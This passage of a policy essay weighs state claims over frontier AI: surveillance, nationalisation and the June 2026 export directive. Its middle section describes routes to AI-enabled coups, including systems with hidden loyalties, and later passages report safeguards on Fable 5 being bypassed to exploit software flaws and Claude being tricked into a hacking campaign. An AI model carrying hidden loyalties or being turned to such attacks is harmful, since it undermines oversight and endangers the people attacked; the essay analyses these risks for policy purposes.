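An "all lawful uses" standard respects the legislature's decisions only if the legislature has made them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel worries that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal in America. He says that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, doesn't protect data that people share with their banks, phone carriers or email providers, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. He slightly overstates this, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers instead. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data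 that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches.

Until recently, the cost of labour protected people from most of this surveillance, because no agency had enough staff to read every message and compare it with every payment. Legislators who left the purchases legal could rely on that limit, whether or not they thought about it. Once AI removes the limit, the surveillance is both possible and lawful, although no representative voted to allow it. Officials who call it the people's choice are treating Congress's silence as consent, the mistake Simmons attributed to Locke.

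Officials may also interpret a law in ways that voters never hear about. Patel recalls that the NSA relied on the Patriot Act of 2001 to collect phone records on nearly everyone in America, on the theory that some of the records might become relevant to an investigation. It did so for years under a secret court order. Voters couldn't have removed anyone for it until 2013, when the public found out from documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden.

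This is a strong reply to the argument from democratic control, but it doesn't show that a developer should decide what the law leaves open. If Congress hasn't considered a practice, Amodei has no more of a mandate to forbid it than Hegseth has to begin it. The law can also fail to anticipate the harm a developer's restrictions might do. If fifty drones approach a warship too fast for anyone on board to approve each shot, a supplier's ban on all autonomous firing, which Congress never voted for, might get the crew killed.

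At least in the case of surveillance, waiting is favoured because a refusal is usually easier to undo. If the agency waits, it can start next year if Congress debates the matter and approves, but if it starts now and Congress disapproves, officials will already have read the files. This reasoning doesn't apply to the crew of the warship, so it supports Anthropic's limit on surveillance better than its limit on weapons.

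More precise contracts would answer part of Luckey's objection. Patel, who admires Anthropic's stand, concedes that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" are ambiguous terms. The imagined company could instead forbid the army to combine purchased records of the movements, payments and searches of citizens who aren't under investigation. An officer could follow that rule without calling the company, though only a law would bind the company's competitors.

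### Power that needs few people

Both sides have so far assumed that voters can remove their officials. An election removes them only because many people act on the result. Clerks count the votes, judges reject false claims of fraud, and soldiers stop taking orders from the loser. Refusals by officials and soldiers have mattered outside elections too. Patel cites the East German border guards and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose instruments showed five American missiles on their way. Petrov judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

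In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. They write that seizing a country has always required the help of many people, any of whom might refuse, but that such AI would let a very small group, perhaps even one person, do it in an established democracy. They describe three routes. Heads of government or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. The leaders of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty to themselves. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

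A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and it needs only twenty people, the chance is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a soldier who sees his whole unit join a coup will probably join too. Large plots are therefore more likely to stay secret than these figures suggest, though they still have more people who might talk than small ones do.

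All-human armies have overthrown many elected governments, and machines that reliably obeyed a constitution would have been safer. The danger therefore depends on whom or what the machines obey. It is also mostly in the future, because people still make up nearly all of every army. But officials are deciding now what to ask of suppliers, and a habit of demanding systems that never refuse would be hard to break later.

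If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, the argument from democratic control has a limit. Officials may claim the decision because voters can remove them, so they can't use the argument to claim tools that would let them stay in office after losing an election. The limit doesn't affect uses such as translating intercepted messages or scheduling repairs with Claude, because these don't weaken elections. But the argument doesn't support giving officials police robots that obey any order, or a system that lists the opposition's organisers. Christiano's view that an assembly may not destroy its citizens' equality leads to much the same limit. Anthropic's two restrictions fall close to it, which is a reason for legislators to take them seriously, but not to leave the matter to Anthropic. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted secretary of defence might welcome such restrictions, out of concern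 about a less scrupulous successor.

### Safeguards on the state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers write and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that nobody has sole access. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers also keeps an army from depending on one supplier, but it would do little to stop a president whose orders every provider's systems obeyed.

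The systems themselves would have to refuse some orders to guard against that danger. Patel favours giving models a robust sense of morality for this reason, but he acknowledges that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". An army might find a model that refuses orders even more alarming than a supplier that refuses them. He likes Amodei's suggestion that companies publish their models' constitutions, the documents that set out the values they want a model to have, so that outsiders can compare and criticise them. But he doesn't want the government to prescribe those values. An official with broad powers over AI safety could call a model manipulative because it tells users that a tariff is unwise, or a security threat because it won't assist with surveillance. Patel admits that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government couldn't misuse in this way.

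Publishing a constitution is a modest safeguard, since readers can't easily tell whether the model follows it and the company is free to ignore their objections. A legislature could do more with a narrow rule, such as one forbidding AI systems in the armed forces from helping anyone stop an election or defy a final court judgment. Patel's fear of official values applies much less to a rule like this, because it restricts only the government's use of AI. He himself wants laws on how the government may use AI.

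If the state built frontier AI itself, outsiders would have fewer ways to refuse. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the United States could more safely put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, under direct government control. She takes no position on whether it should. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with powers from Congress. She models its membership on the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants, which has up to five members, all confirmed by the Senate and no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy may reject that board's recommendations, but the AGI project would have to obey its own board. Before the project trained a new model, used it internally or gave it wider access to other systems,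 its engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that doing so was safe.

She also wants to protect people who object. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people, and finally from the board. People with safety concerns could take them to a panel outside their chain of command, through a representative who kept their names secret, and appeal if the panel ruled against them. A special inspector general could check whether the project was following its rules.

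These proposals would probably make an accident less likely, and the protections for staff could help an engineer who discovered a plot. But they would do much less to stop a president from misusing a system that works as designed. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategic uses to others, partly so that the board doesn't become too powerful. She includes internal power grabs among the crises that the project should plan for, and says that the wider risk of concentrated power needs serious attention but is beyond her report's scope. The board could therefore be right, on technical safety grounds, to approve a system that would carry out an illegal order. A centralised project would also remove the rival providers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar rely on. And a channel for dissent is useful only while people do enough of the work to notice something wrong.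 Dealing with abuse by officials would require Congress to be able to see how they were using the system and a court to be able to stop them.

### Company leaders

Government officials and developers' chief executives should both have to answer who could stop them from using frontier AI to take or keep power, and whether those people would find out in time. Luckey is right that voters can't dismiss a chief executive. Directors and shareholders sometimes can, but they may not want to while the company is making money.

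Employees are a better check on executives than Luckey acknowledges. Google's executives took on Project Maven and gave it up after thousands of employees objected, though Luckey describes the episode as executives overruling the government. A company whose models do most of its engineering will need fewer employees, so a future chief executive could ignore them more easily. The third route to a coup, exclusive access to a system, may even be easier for a company leader, who can use a new model for months before outsiders know it exists.

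In other ways a company is easier to stop than a government. It has no army or courts, officials can search its offices, and its customers can go to a competitor. These protections depend on its lead being small.

A company's leader might sell the army a system with a hidden loyalty to the company, or an official might press a developer for one loyal to him personally rather than to his office. In both cases the contract's usage restrictions would be useless, because the system would be following someone else's instructions. A government therefore has good grounds to inspect any model before its army depends on it, which strengthens the access claim. But if the only inspectors answer to the president, they can't reassure anyone who fears that the model is loyal to the president, so Congress or the courts would need their own inspectors.

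## The argument from public investment, and the question of ownership

Taxpayers paid for much of what frontier AI depends on, and some people conclude that the public is entitled to a share of the companies that build it. Unlike the appeals to security and democracy, this argument doesn't depend on the technology being dangerous, and would apply equally to a harmless invention that made a few people very rich.

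### What the public paid for

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known version of the argument in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She pointed out that American government agencies had financed the internet, satellite navigation and other technologies that Apple later combined in the iPhone. The public took the early risks, and private investors collected most of the profits. Around 2010, for example, the Department of Energy guaranteed a loan of $535 million to the solar company Solyndra and lent the carmaker Tesla $465 million. Solyndra went bankrupt at taxpayers' expense. Tesla thrived, but taxpayers got back only their loan with interest. Mazzucato thinks a state investing like this should share in the gains, so that it can use them to cover its losses on failed investments.

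Frontier AI has a similar history, since public grants supported research on neural networks long before the technology was profitable. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, extends the argument from money to knowledge. Developers trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, which he calls a public resource far more valuable than oil. He says they mostly did this without permission or payment, so millions of people's work "has essentially been stolen".

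Robert Nozick gave the classic reply to such claims in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment, even if the residents enjoy reading them. By the same reasoning, an agency that paid for research and let anyone use the results can't demand shares thirty years later in a company that used them. Nozick also doubted that people come to own a thing by adding something to it. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea has probably wasted the juice rather than acquired the sea.

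But Nozick also held that owners must have acquired their property justly, and that anyone who took something unjustly must make up for it. If Sanders is right about theft, Nozick's theory supports him to that extent, but developers would owe the writers and programmers whose work they took, not the US Treasury. Many of those people aren't American. The early research wasn't all American either, since Canada paid for some of the most important work on neural networks.

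Developers can also say that they have already repaid the state. Companies ordinarily pay for the roads, courts and schools they use through taxes, and a state that wants more can put it in the contract. The Department of Energy could have asked Tesla for a share of its success. This is a good answer to a claim on existing companies for past research, but it doesn't rule out higher taxes or cover help that developers have yet to receive. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. A developer that dislikes such terms can turn down the help.

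The American government's deal with Intel in August 2025 was less straightforward. According to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*, the government turned $8.9 billion in grants into a 10 per cent stake. It had already allocated the grants but not yet paid them, so Intel gave up shares for money it was already expecting.

### Whether property comes before the law

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel reject Nozick's assumption that people can own things before any government makes laws. They argue that markets cannot exist without government, or government without taxes, so it makes little sense to think of pre-tax income as something people own and the state then takes. In their view, people own what a just legal system, including its taxes, leaves them with.

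Their view is especially plausible for companies. If the imagined company's model wrecked a hospital, its shareholders could lose no more than they had invested, a protection they have only because a legislature granted it. On this view, the shareholders can't object to Sanders's plan just by saying that the shares are theirs. They would have to argue that letting the state take half of a company makes a legal system worse or less fair.

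They might win that argument. Murphy and Nagel remove an objection to state ownership but don't give a reason for it. The rules of chess are conventional too, but a losing player may not change them mid-game. People choose investments and careers based on the existing rules. And if property is whatever the law makes it, a constitutional right to compensation is as much a part of property as the tax code is.

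### Profits and votes

A share usually gives its holder part of the profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings, but a company can issue shares that separate the two. Suppose the imagined company has 1,000 shares with one vote each. The founders hold 510 and other investors hold 490, and the company pays its shareholders $100 million a year. The table shows what the state would get if the company issued it new shares.

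| The state's holding | Its yearly income | Its votes | The founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 non-voting shares | $20 million | None | 51% |
| 250 voting shares | $20 million | 20% | 40.8% |
| 1,000 voting shares | $50 million | 50% | 25.5% |
| One "golden share" | None | A veto over listed decisions | 51% |

With non-voting shares, the state collects a fifth of the profits, but the founders still win every vote, including one to sell the model to a foreign police force. If the same shares carry votes, the state can join other investors to outvote the founders. With half the votes, it can block anything that needs a majority, and Sanders proposes roughly this. A golden share gives the state control but no share of the profits.

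The Intel stake resembles the top row, because the government got no board seat and no independent say in shareholders' votes. The government also has a golden share in U.S. Steel. According to the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, the government used that share to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois.

Public investment supports the top row at most. A bank that lends money to a restaurant expects repayment, not a say in the menu, and an investor who wants a say has to bargain for it. Officials who want votes or vetoes need another argument, such as one from security or democracy. They may not need shares at all, since the government got Anthropic's Fable 5 switched off in June without owning any of the company.

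### From purchase terms to seizure

Soft nationalisation means that a government gains increasing influence over companies that stay in private hands. It can begin with conditions on purchases, such as the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Officials may also join a company's board, where they see its plans early and vote on them. But directors generally have to act in the company's interest, so an official who votes as her ministry wants may be breaking company law. An equity stake brings income, votes or both (see table).

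Compelled production is more intrusive, because the company has to make something it doesn't want to make. The Defense Production Act is the usual tool, though a government can use it to make modest demands. The Cairo Review notes that the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers share their safety test results. Ordering a company to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks would be much harder, because no such product exists yet and officials may not be able to specify it.

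Finally, the state can seize the company and compensate its owners. This is not necessarily the most coercive measure, because losing the government's business can hurt owners more than selling the company to it at a fair price. Kalash thinks the nationalisation of AI has already begun, but he counts subsidies and export controls as nationalisation, a definition that would also cover many subsidised farms.

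### Paying for a company whose staff can leave

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The Supreme Court has said the rule is meant to keep the government from making a few people bear a burden that, in fairness, the whole public should share.

Sanders's plan is formally a tax that companies pay in stock, and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the 47 per cent of one year's crop it had ordered them to hand over, even though the growers kept a right to part of any proceeds. A demand for half of a company's shares looks rather similar. Sanders's defenders could answer that Congress, unlike the raisin officials, would be using its power to tax.

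Compensation normally means the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, which is difficult to apply to a developer. Suppose investors value the imagined company at $10 billion, made up of $2 billion for its computers, $1 billion for its current model and $7 billion for the models they expect its staff to build. The state seizes it, and the people responsible for 60 per cent of that future work leave. The state now owns a company worth $5.8 billion (2 + 1 + 0.4 × 7). Taxpayers lose $4.2 billion if the state pays the original $10 billion, while shareholders bear that loss, which the seizure caused, if it pays only $5.8 billion.

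American courts generally base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained, which favours the higher price. During the Second World War the army took over a laundry in Omaha, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owners were owed payment for the customers they had lost as well as for the use of the plant. A court might still doubt that a company owns the future work of people who can resign at any time. The state can't make them stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour.

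In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, argues that coercion could destroy most of what the state wanted. There is no formula for building the best models, jhallard writes, and much depends on the unwritten knowledge of a few researchers, who can move freely to competitors in California. Many of them are already rich enough to leave on principle. jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove its model's refusals. Staff take twice as long as usual, three or four important people resign, and investors start to worry about political risk. The government has to rescue the company and ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

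This is an invented story, and it depends on other developers being free to hire the people who leave. If a state took over all of its developers at once, their staff would have fewer places to go, at least within the country. The loss would also be smaller if models came to do most of the research, because more of a company's value would then lie in weights and computers, which the state would keep when staff left.

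### The proposals of 2026

Hajdari (2026) observes that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump all want the public to have a stake in AI but disagree about its size. They also disagree about control. Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent of the stock of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund a year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

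The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. The private owners of the other half would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many of them don't yet make a profit, and describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

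Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that AI will destroy huge numbers of jobs can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. Their predictions give the state a reason to make them help people who lose their jobs, but the state could also fund that help through taxes.

Trump prefers a partnership to a tax. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that the talks have been about companies handing over shares voluntarily, and that Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. By July, OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes this as paying Trump not to attack the company. If so, the gift fails the test that Simmons applied to tacit consent,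 because refusing would harm the company. But Altman's early interest suggests that OpenAI may want the government to profit from its success. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In November, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described government stakes as a prospect.

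Kalash would accept stakes of 1 to 5 per cent under strict conditions. A separate fund would hold the stakes, with few or no voting rights, and the companies would get no immunity from competition law, safety rules or lawsuits. He worries that a state that owns part of a developer may regulate it too leniently. The People's Policy Project replies that critics accuse state owners of regulating too little, to protect their profits, and also of regulating too much, because they don't care about profits. It thinks the outcome depends on what the officials want. It also praises ownership for letting officials act at once, without waiting years for a statute or a formal rule. That speed could help in an emergency, but officials gain it by skipping the legal basis, public reasons and hearing that make an order legitimate.

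In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take the companies and pay their owners nothing, because a few rich men shouldn't hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. His *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars a year earlier, sets out a legal route. It notes that Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953, and that the steel ruling stands in the way of a seizure. But it says that if the companies needed a bailout, the government could dictate prices close to confiscation or put them into receivership. Ackerman also wants Congress to restore the lapsed power and the Supreme Court to abandon the steel ruling, even if Congress has to add justices first.

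A state may sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying for it. Virginia once made landowners cut down red cedars that spread disease to apple orchards, and in 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to pay for the trees. By analogy, if a model really is a weapon of mass destruction, the state may be able to shut it down without compensation. But Ackerman wants the state to keep what it takes, and even the lapsed power he wants to revive required fair payment. Abandoning the steel ruling would also remove its limits on every future president, including ones he would fear.

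Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if the two companies fail as investments, the state should turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computers like a public water or power company. Compensation would then be a smaller problem, because shares in a failing company are cheap. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, and investors hadn't rejected it by early December. The plan's weak point is staffing. Schneier and Sanders say that talented people make these companies valuable, but they would pay them like civil servants and let the dissatisfied leave. This might work if a crash had also left private employers unable to pay more.

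Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both full nationalisation and partial stakes. He argues that nobody knows in advance which designs will succeed, so officials who pick winners will suppress the companies that would have discovered better ones. He also fears for free speech, because a government that can use its special share to keep a steel plant open could similarly pressure an AI company over what its model tells people. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His speech argument is strong against stakes that carry votes or vetoes, but weaker against a small passive stake. His example of regulatory capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board, regulated private airlines without owning them, so avoiding public ownership wouldn't prevent capture.

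The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that a government share in a company's profits "inevitably" becomes a say in how the company is run. That is too strong, because a fund without voting rights can stay passive for decades. But a government that also regulates the company and buys from it can influence it in other ways.

### What oil nationalisation delivered

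Sanders cites Alaska and Norway, which both turned oil money into public funds. Alaska did so without owning the oil companies. It charges them for oil from state land, taxes them and saves part of the money. In 2025 its fund paid each resident $1,000. Norway owns 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor, but its fund, worth more than $2 trillion, is separate from that stake and invests in thousands of foreign companies to make the country less dependent on oil. Sanders's fund would do nearly the opposite, by holding half of each company in a single industry with no right to sell.

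Nationalisation did let countries decide how much oil to pump and who could buy it. Before that, as Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, twentieth-century oil companies held exclusive rights over land in the countries where they drilled, which weakened those countries' authority over their own territory.

When states took over their oil industries, production depended largely on whether skilled staff stayed and foreigners kept buying the oil. Iran nationalised its British-run industry in 1951. British technicians left, a boycott nearly stopped exports, and in 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup. Saudi Arabia bought the American-owned company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept many of its foreign staff, and production continued. Venezuela's state oil company also did well for years, until the government dismissed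 about 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002 and 2003. By most estimates, output never returned to its earlier level.

A developer would probably suffer more from such losses than an oil company, because a model goes out of date within months, whereas oil stays in the ground while a country trains new engineers. As Yew and colleagues acknowledge, oil is also tied to a place, while companies promote AI as something every country can develop for itself. A government that seized its developers would therefore not gain an asset comparable to an oilfield, because customers could turn to foreign models.

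Public ownership also hasn't made oil companies serve every public purpose. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, by the two authors who later proposed nationalising failed developers, argues that dependence on oil companies has held Norway back from acting on climate change. They expect a state with large AI holdings to favour weak rules and rapid adoption, and would rather tax the industry and build public models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, to compete with it. But Norway also taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, and a government that relies on those taxes has much the same reason to want the companies to prosper. The tax they mention on data centres' energy use would likewise bring in more money as the data centres grew. A legislature could weaken that incentive by putting the money into a fund that invests in other industries, as Norway does.

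## What is owed to people in other countries

Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, although developers train their models on writing from all over the world and sell them in many countries. A denial claim is harder on foreigners, because it stops them from buying the models at all. The clearest case so far is the order the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026.

### The directive of 12 June

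Anthropic had released two versions of one model three days earlier. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose safeguards block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several flaws and written code to exploit one of them.

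The directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign staff. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so showing it to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as sending it to France. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

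In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". In later tests, Anthropic found that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Officials, however, said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

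Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave the reason for the licence requirement in his letter to Anthropic. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks this fear had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it "without precedent" to require a licence on those grounds for every foreign person, whatever their country.

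It is also unclear whether the law covers access to a model at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, and that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. The department could reply that a rival can put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that no such review was required.

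On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. He explained that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). So American officials and an American company decided when a hospital in Lyon could use the model again, without anyone in Lyon taking part.

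### Why the company's home state?

The usual basis for a state's claim on frontier AI is territorial jurisdiction, its right to make and enforce rules for what happens on its territory. There is good reason for such a right because, as Waldron points out, people living side by side need somebody to settle their disputes. Anthropic has its headquarters in the United States, and somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous model.

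Territory explains why American officials may give Anthropic orders, but not which orders they may give. A mayor may close a bridge in her town, but that doesn't entitle her to ignore people in the next town who cross it to reach their hospital. Territory also gives several states some control over the same model. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that a Taiwanese company dominates the manufacture of advanced chips and a Dutch one leads in the machines that print them. If only location mattered, Taiwan and the Netherlands could each withhold what their companies make, and the American government would have no grounds to complain.

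Natural resources might offer a better model. In 1962 many states had only recently become independent, and foreign companies still controlled much of their oil and minerals. That year, UN General Assembly resolution 1803 declared that peoples and nations have "permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources", which they must use for their own people's well-being. An official could argue that the United States has the same claim to frontier AI that Chile has to its copper.

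But copper lies under Chile whoever mines it, whereas people from many countries made Fable possible by writing the text it was trained on. The principle might support a claim by those people's countries, though it doesn't fit their case very well either, because Chile can sell its copper only once, while a French novel is still on sale in France after a developer trains a model on it. The resolution's supporters also wanted to make weak states less dependent on foreigners, so it would be odd to cite the resolution to justify a power that leaves those states more dependent.

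In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asked who should have a vote. A group can't settle this by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote on it. Goodin thought the best answer was everyone whose interests a decision might affect. Since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, he concluded that this meant practically everyone in the world.

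That can't be right as it stands. Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman, whose choice will change all their lives but isn't theirs to vote on. Similarly, a French developer may gain customers when Fable goes offline, but that doesn't entitle it to a say in the decision. It seems defensible to require only that a state hear people before it puts their safety or livelihood at risk, and that it give reasons that don't treat their interests as worthless. Goodin himself considered substitutes for a world electorate, such as making states compensate the outsiders they harm.

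### Whether citizens come first

Officials may listen to foreigners and still prefer their own citizens. Thomas Nagel defended a strong form of this preference in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that people owe one another economic fairness only if they live under the same government, because that government forces rules on them and claims to act in their name. They owe everyone else basic humanitarian help and respect for human rights. Nagel applied this to immigration, arguing that a state enforces its border rules against foreigners but doesn't ask them to accept the rules as their own, so it need not show that the rules treat them as equals.

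An export ban looks similar, at least for customers abroad. Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco are in a different position because they live under American law and pay American taxes. On Nagel's account, the government seems to owe them much of the fairness it owes their American colleagues. The part of the directive that covered them is therefore one of the hardest to defend, though a believer in national priority might expect it to be the easiest because it concerned people on American soil.

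David Miller, another defender of national priority, adds an argument about responsibility. He imagines two countries that start out equally rich. Affluenza spends what it has, while Ecologia looks after its resources and ends up better off. Miller doesn't think Ecologia must share the difference. By analogy, a country that paid for universities and research might not owe equal shares in AI to one that neglected them. But most countries never had a comparable choice. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity* that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that one cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars. Miller also thinks nations must protect basic rights beyond their borders.

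Cosmopolitans reply that nobody chooses where to be born, so a person's interests shouldn't count for less because of her nationality. They can still accept states looking after their own people. In 1988 Goodin suggested that special duties to fellow citizens divide up duties that everyone owes to everyone, much as each lifeguard on a long beach watches one stretch because swimmers are safer than if every lifeguard tried to watch everyone. On this view, states also have duties to people whose own state doesn't protect them, just as nearby lifeguards must help a swimmer drowning where no lifeguard is posted.

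Cosmopolitans can also use Nagel's argument against him by saying that a state needs, if anything, more justification for restricting people when it doesn't claim to act for them.

### A defensive tool and an ally

Suppose a government withholds a model that an ally's hospitals use to find flaws in their software. The directive did something close to this. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the directive then barred Britain along with everyone else. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, expressing disbelief that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would do this.

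Hospitals that can't defend themselves put lives at risk, so even Nagel's minimal duties apply to some extent. Withholding the model from defenders doesn't disarm attackers, who can use open-weight models or sign up for commercial ones under false names. It also doesn't always protect people at home. Suppose the home country's experts can use the model to check 300 common programs a year, and an ally's experts can check another 200. Whoever finds a flaw reports it, and the program's maker repairs it for every user. If home hospitals rely on 150 of the 200 programs the ally would have checked, the ban leaves those hospitals running 150 unchecked programs.

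A government also owes more to people who already rely on a service than to people it has never served. A country may have had no duty to build a lighthouse, but it wrongs sailors if it turns off the light without telling them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia and China also built their own, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Fried reports that after the June directive, a French government advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch".

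The government need not give allies everything at once. If an ally's agency can't keep a model safe from thieves, the government may insist on better security first. It owes allies something closer to what Woodward and Rogoyski recommend: published criteria, consultation beforehand, and schemes that keep hospitals and security agencies connected when ordinary customers lose access. The second letter in June shows that officials could make exceptions. But Anthropic described the organisations the letter covered as American, and it was still negotiating over its partners abroad when the controls ended.

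An ally also has reason to worry about what a government might ask for in return for access. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a technology partnership with the United States. The two governments negotiated that deal, but a country whose hospitals have just lost their defences is in a poor position to negotiate.

### A weapon and a rival

National priority and cosmopolitanism agree most closely on denying hostile states the ability to attack. In 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Claude into doing most of the work. A government has a duty to protect its citizens from such attacks, and a cosmopolitan has just as much reason to stop them because the victims matter wherever they live.

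This reason applies to a rival's hackers and to those who would pass the model on to them, but not to everyone with a rival's passport, let alone everyone without an American one. If officials can't tell a hacker from a student, a temporary ban on a whole country might be proportionate. But the directive covered the whole world because of a danger it attributed to a few countries.

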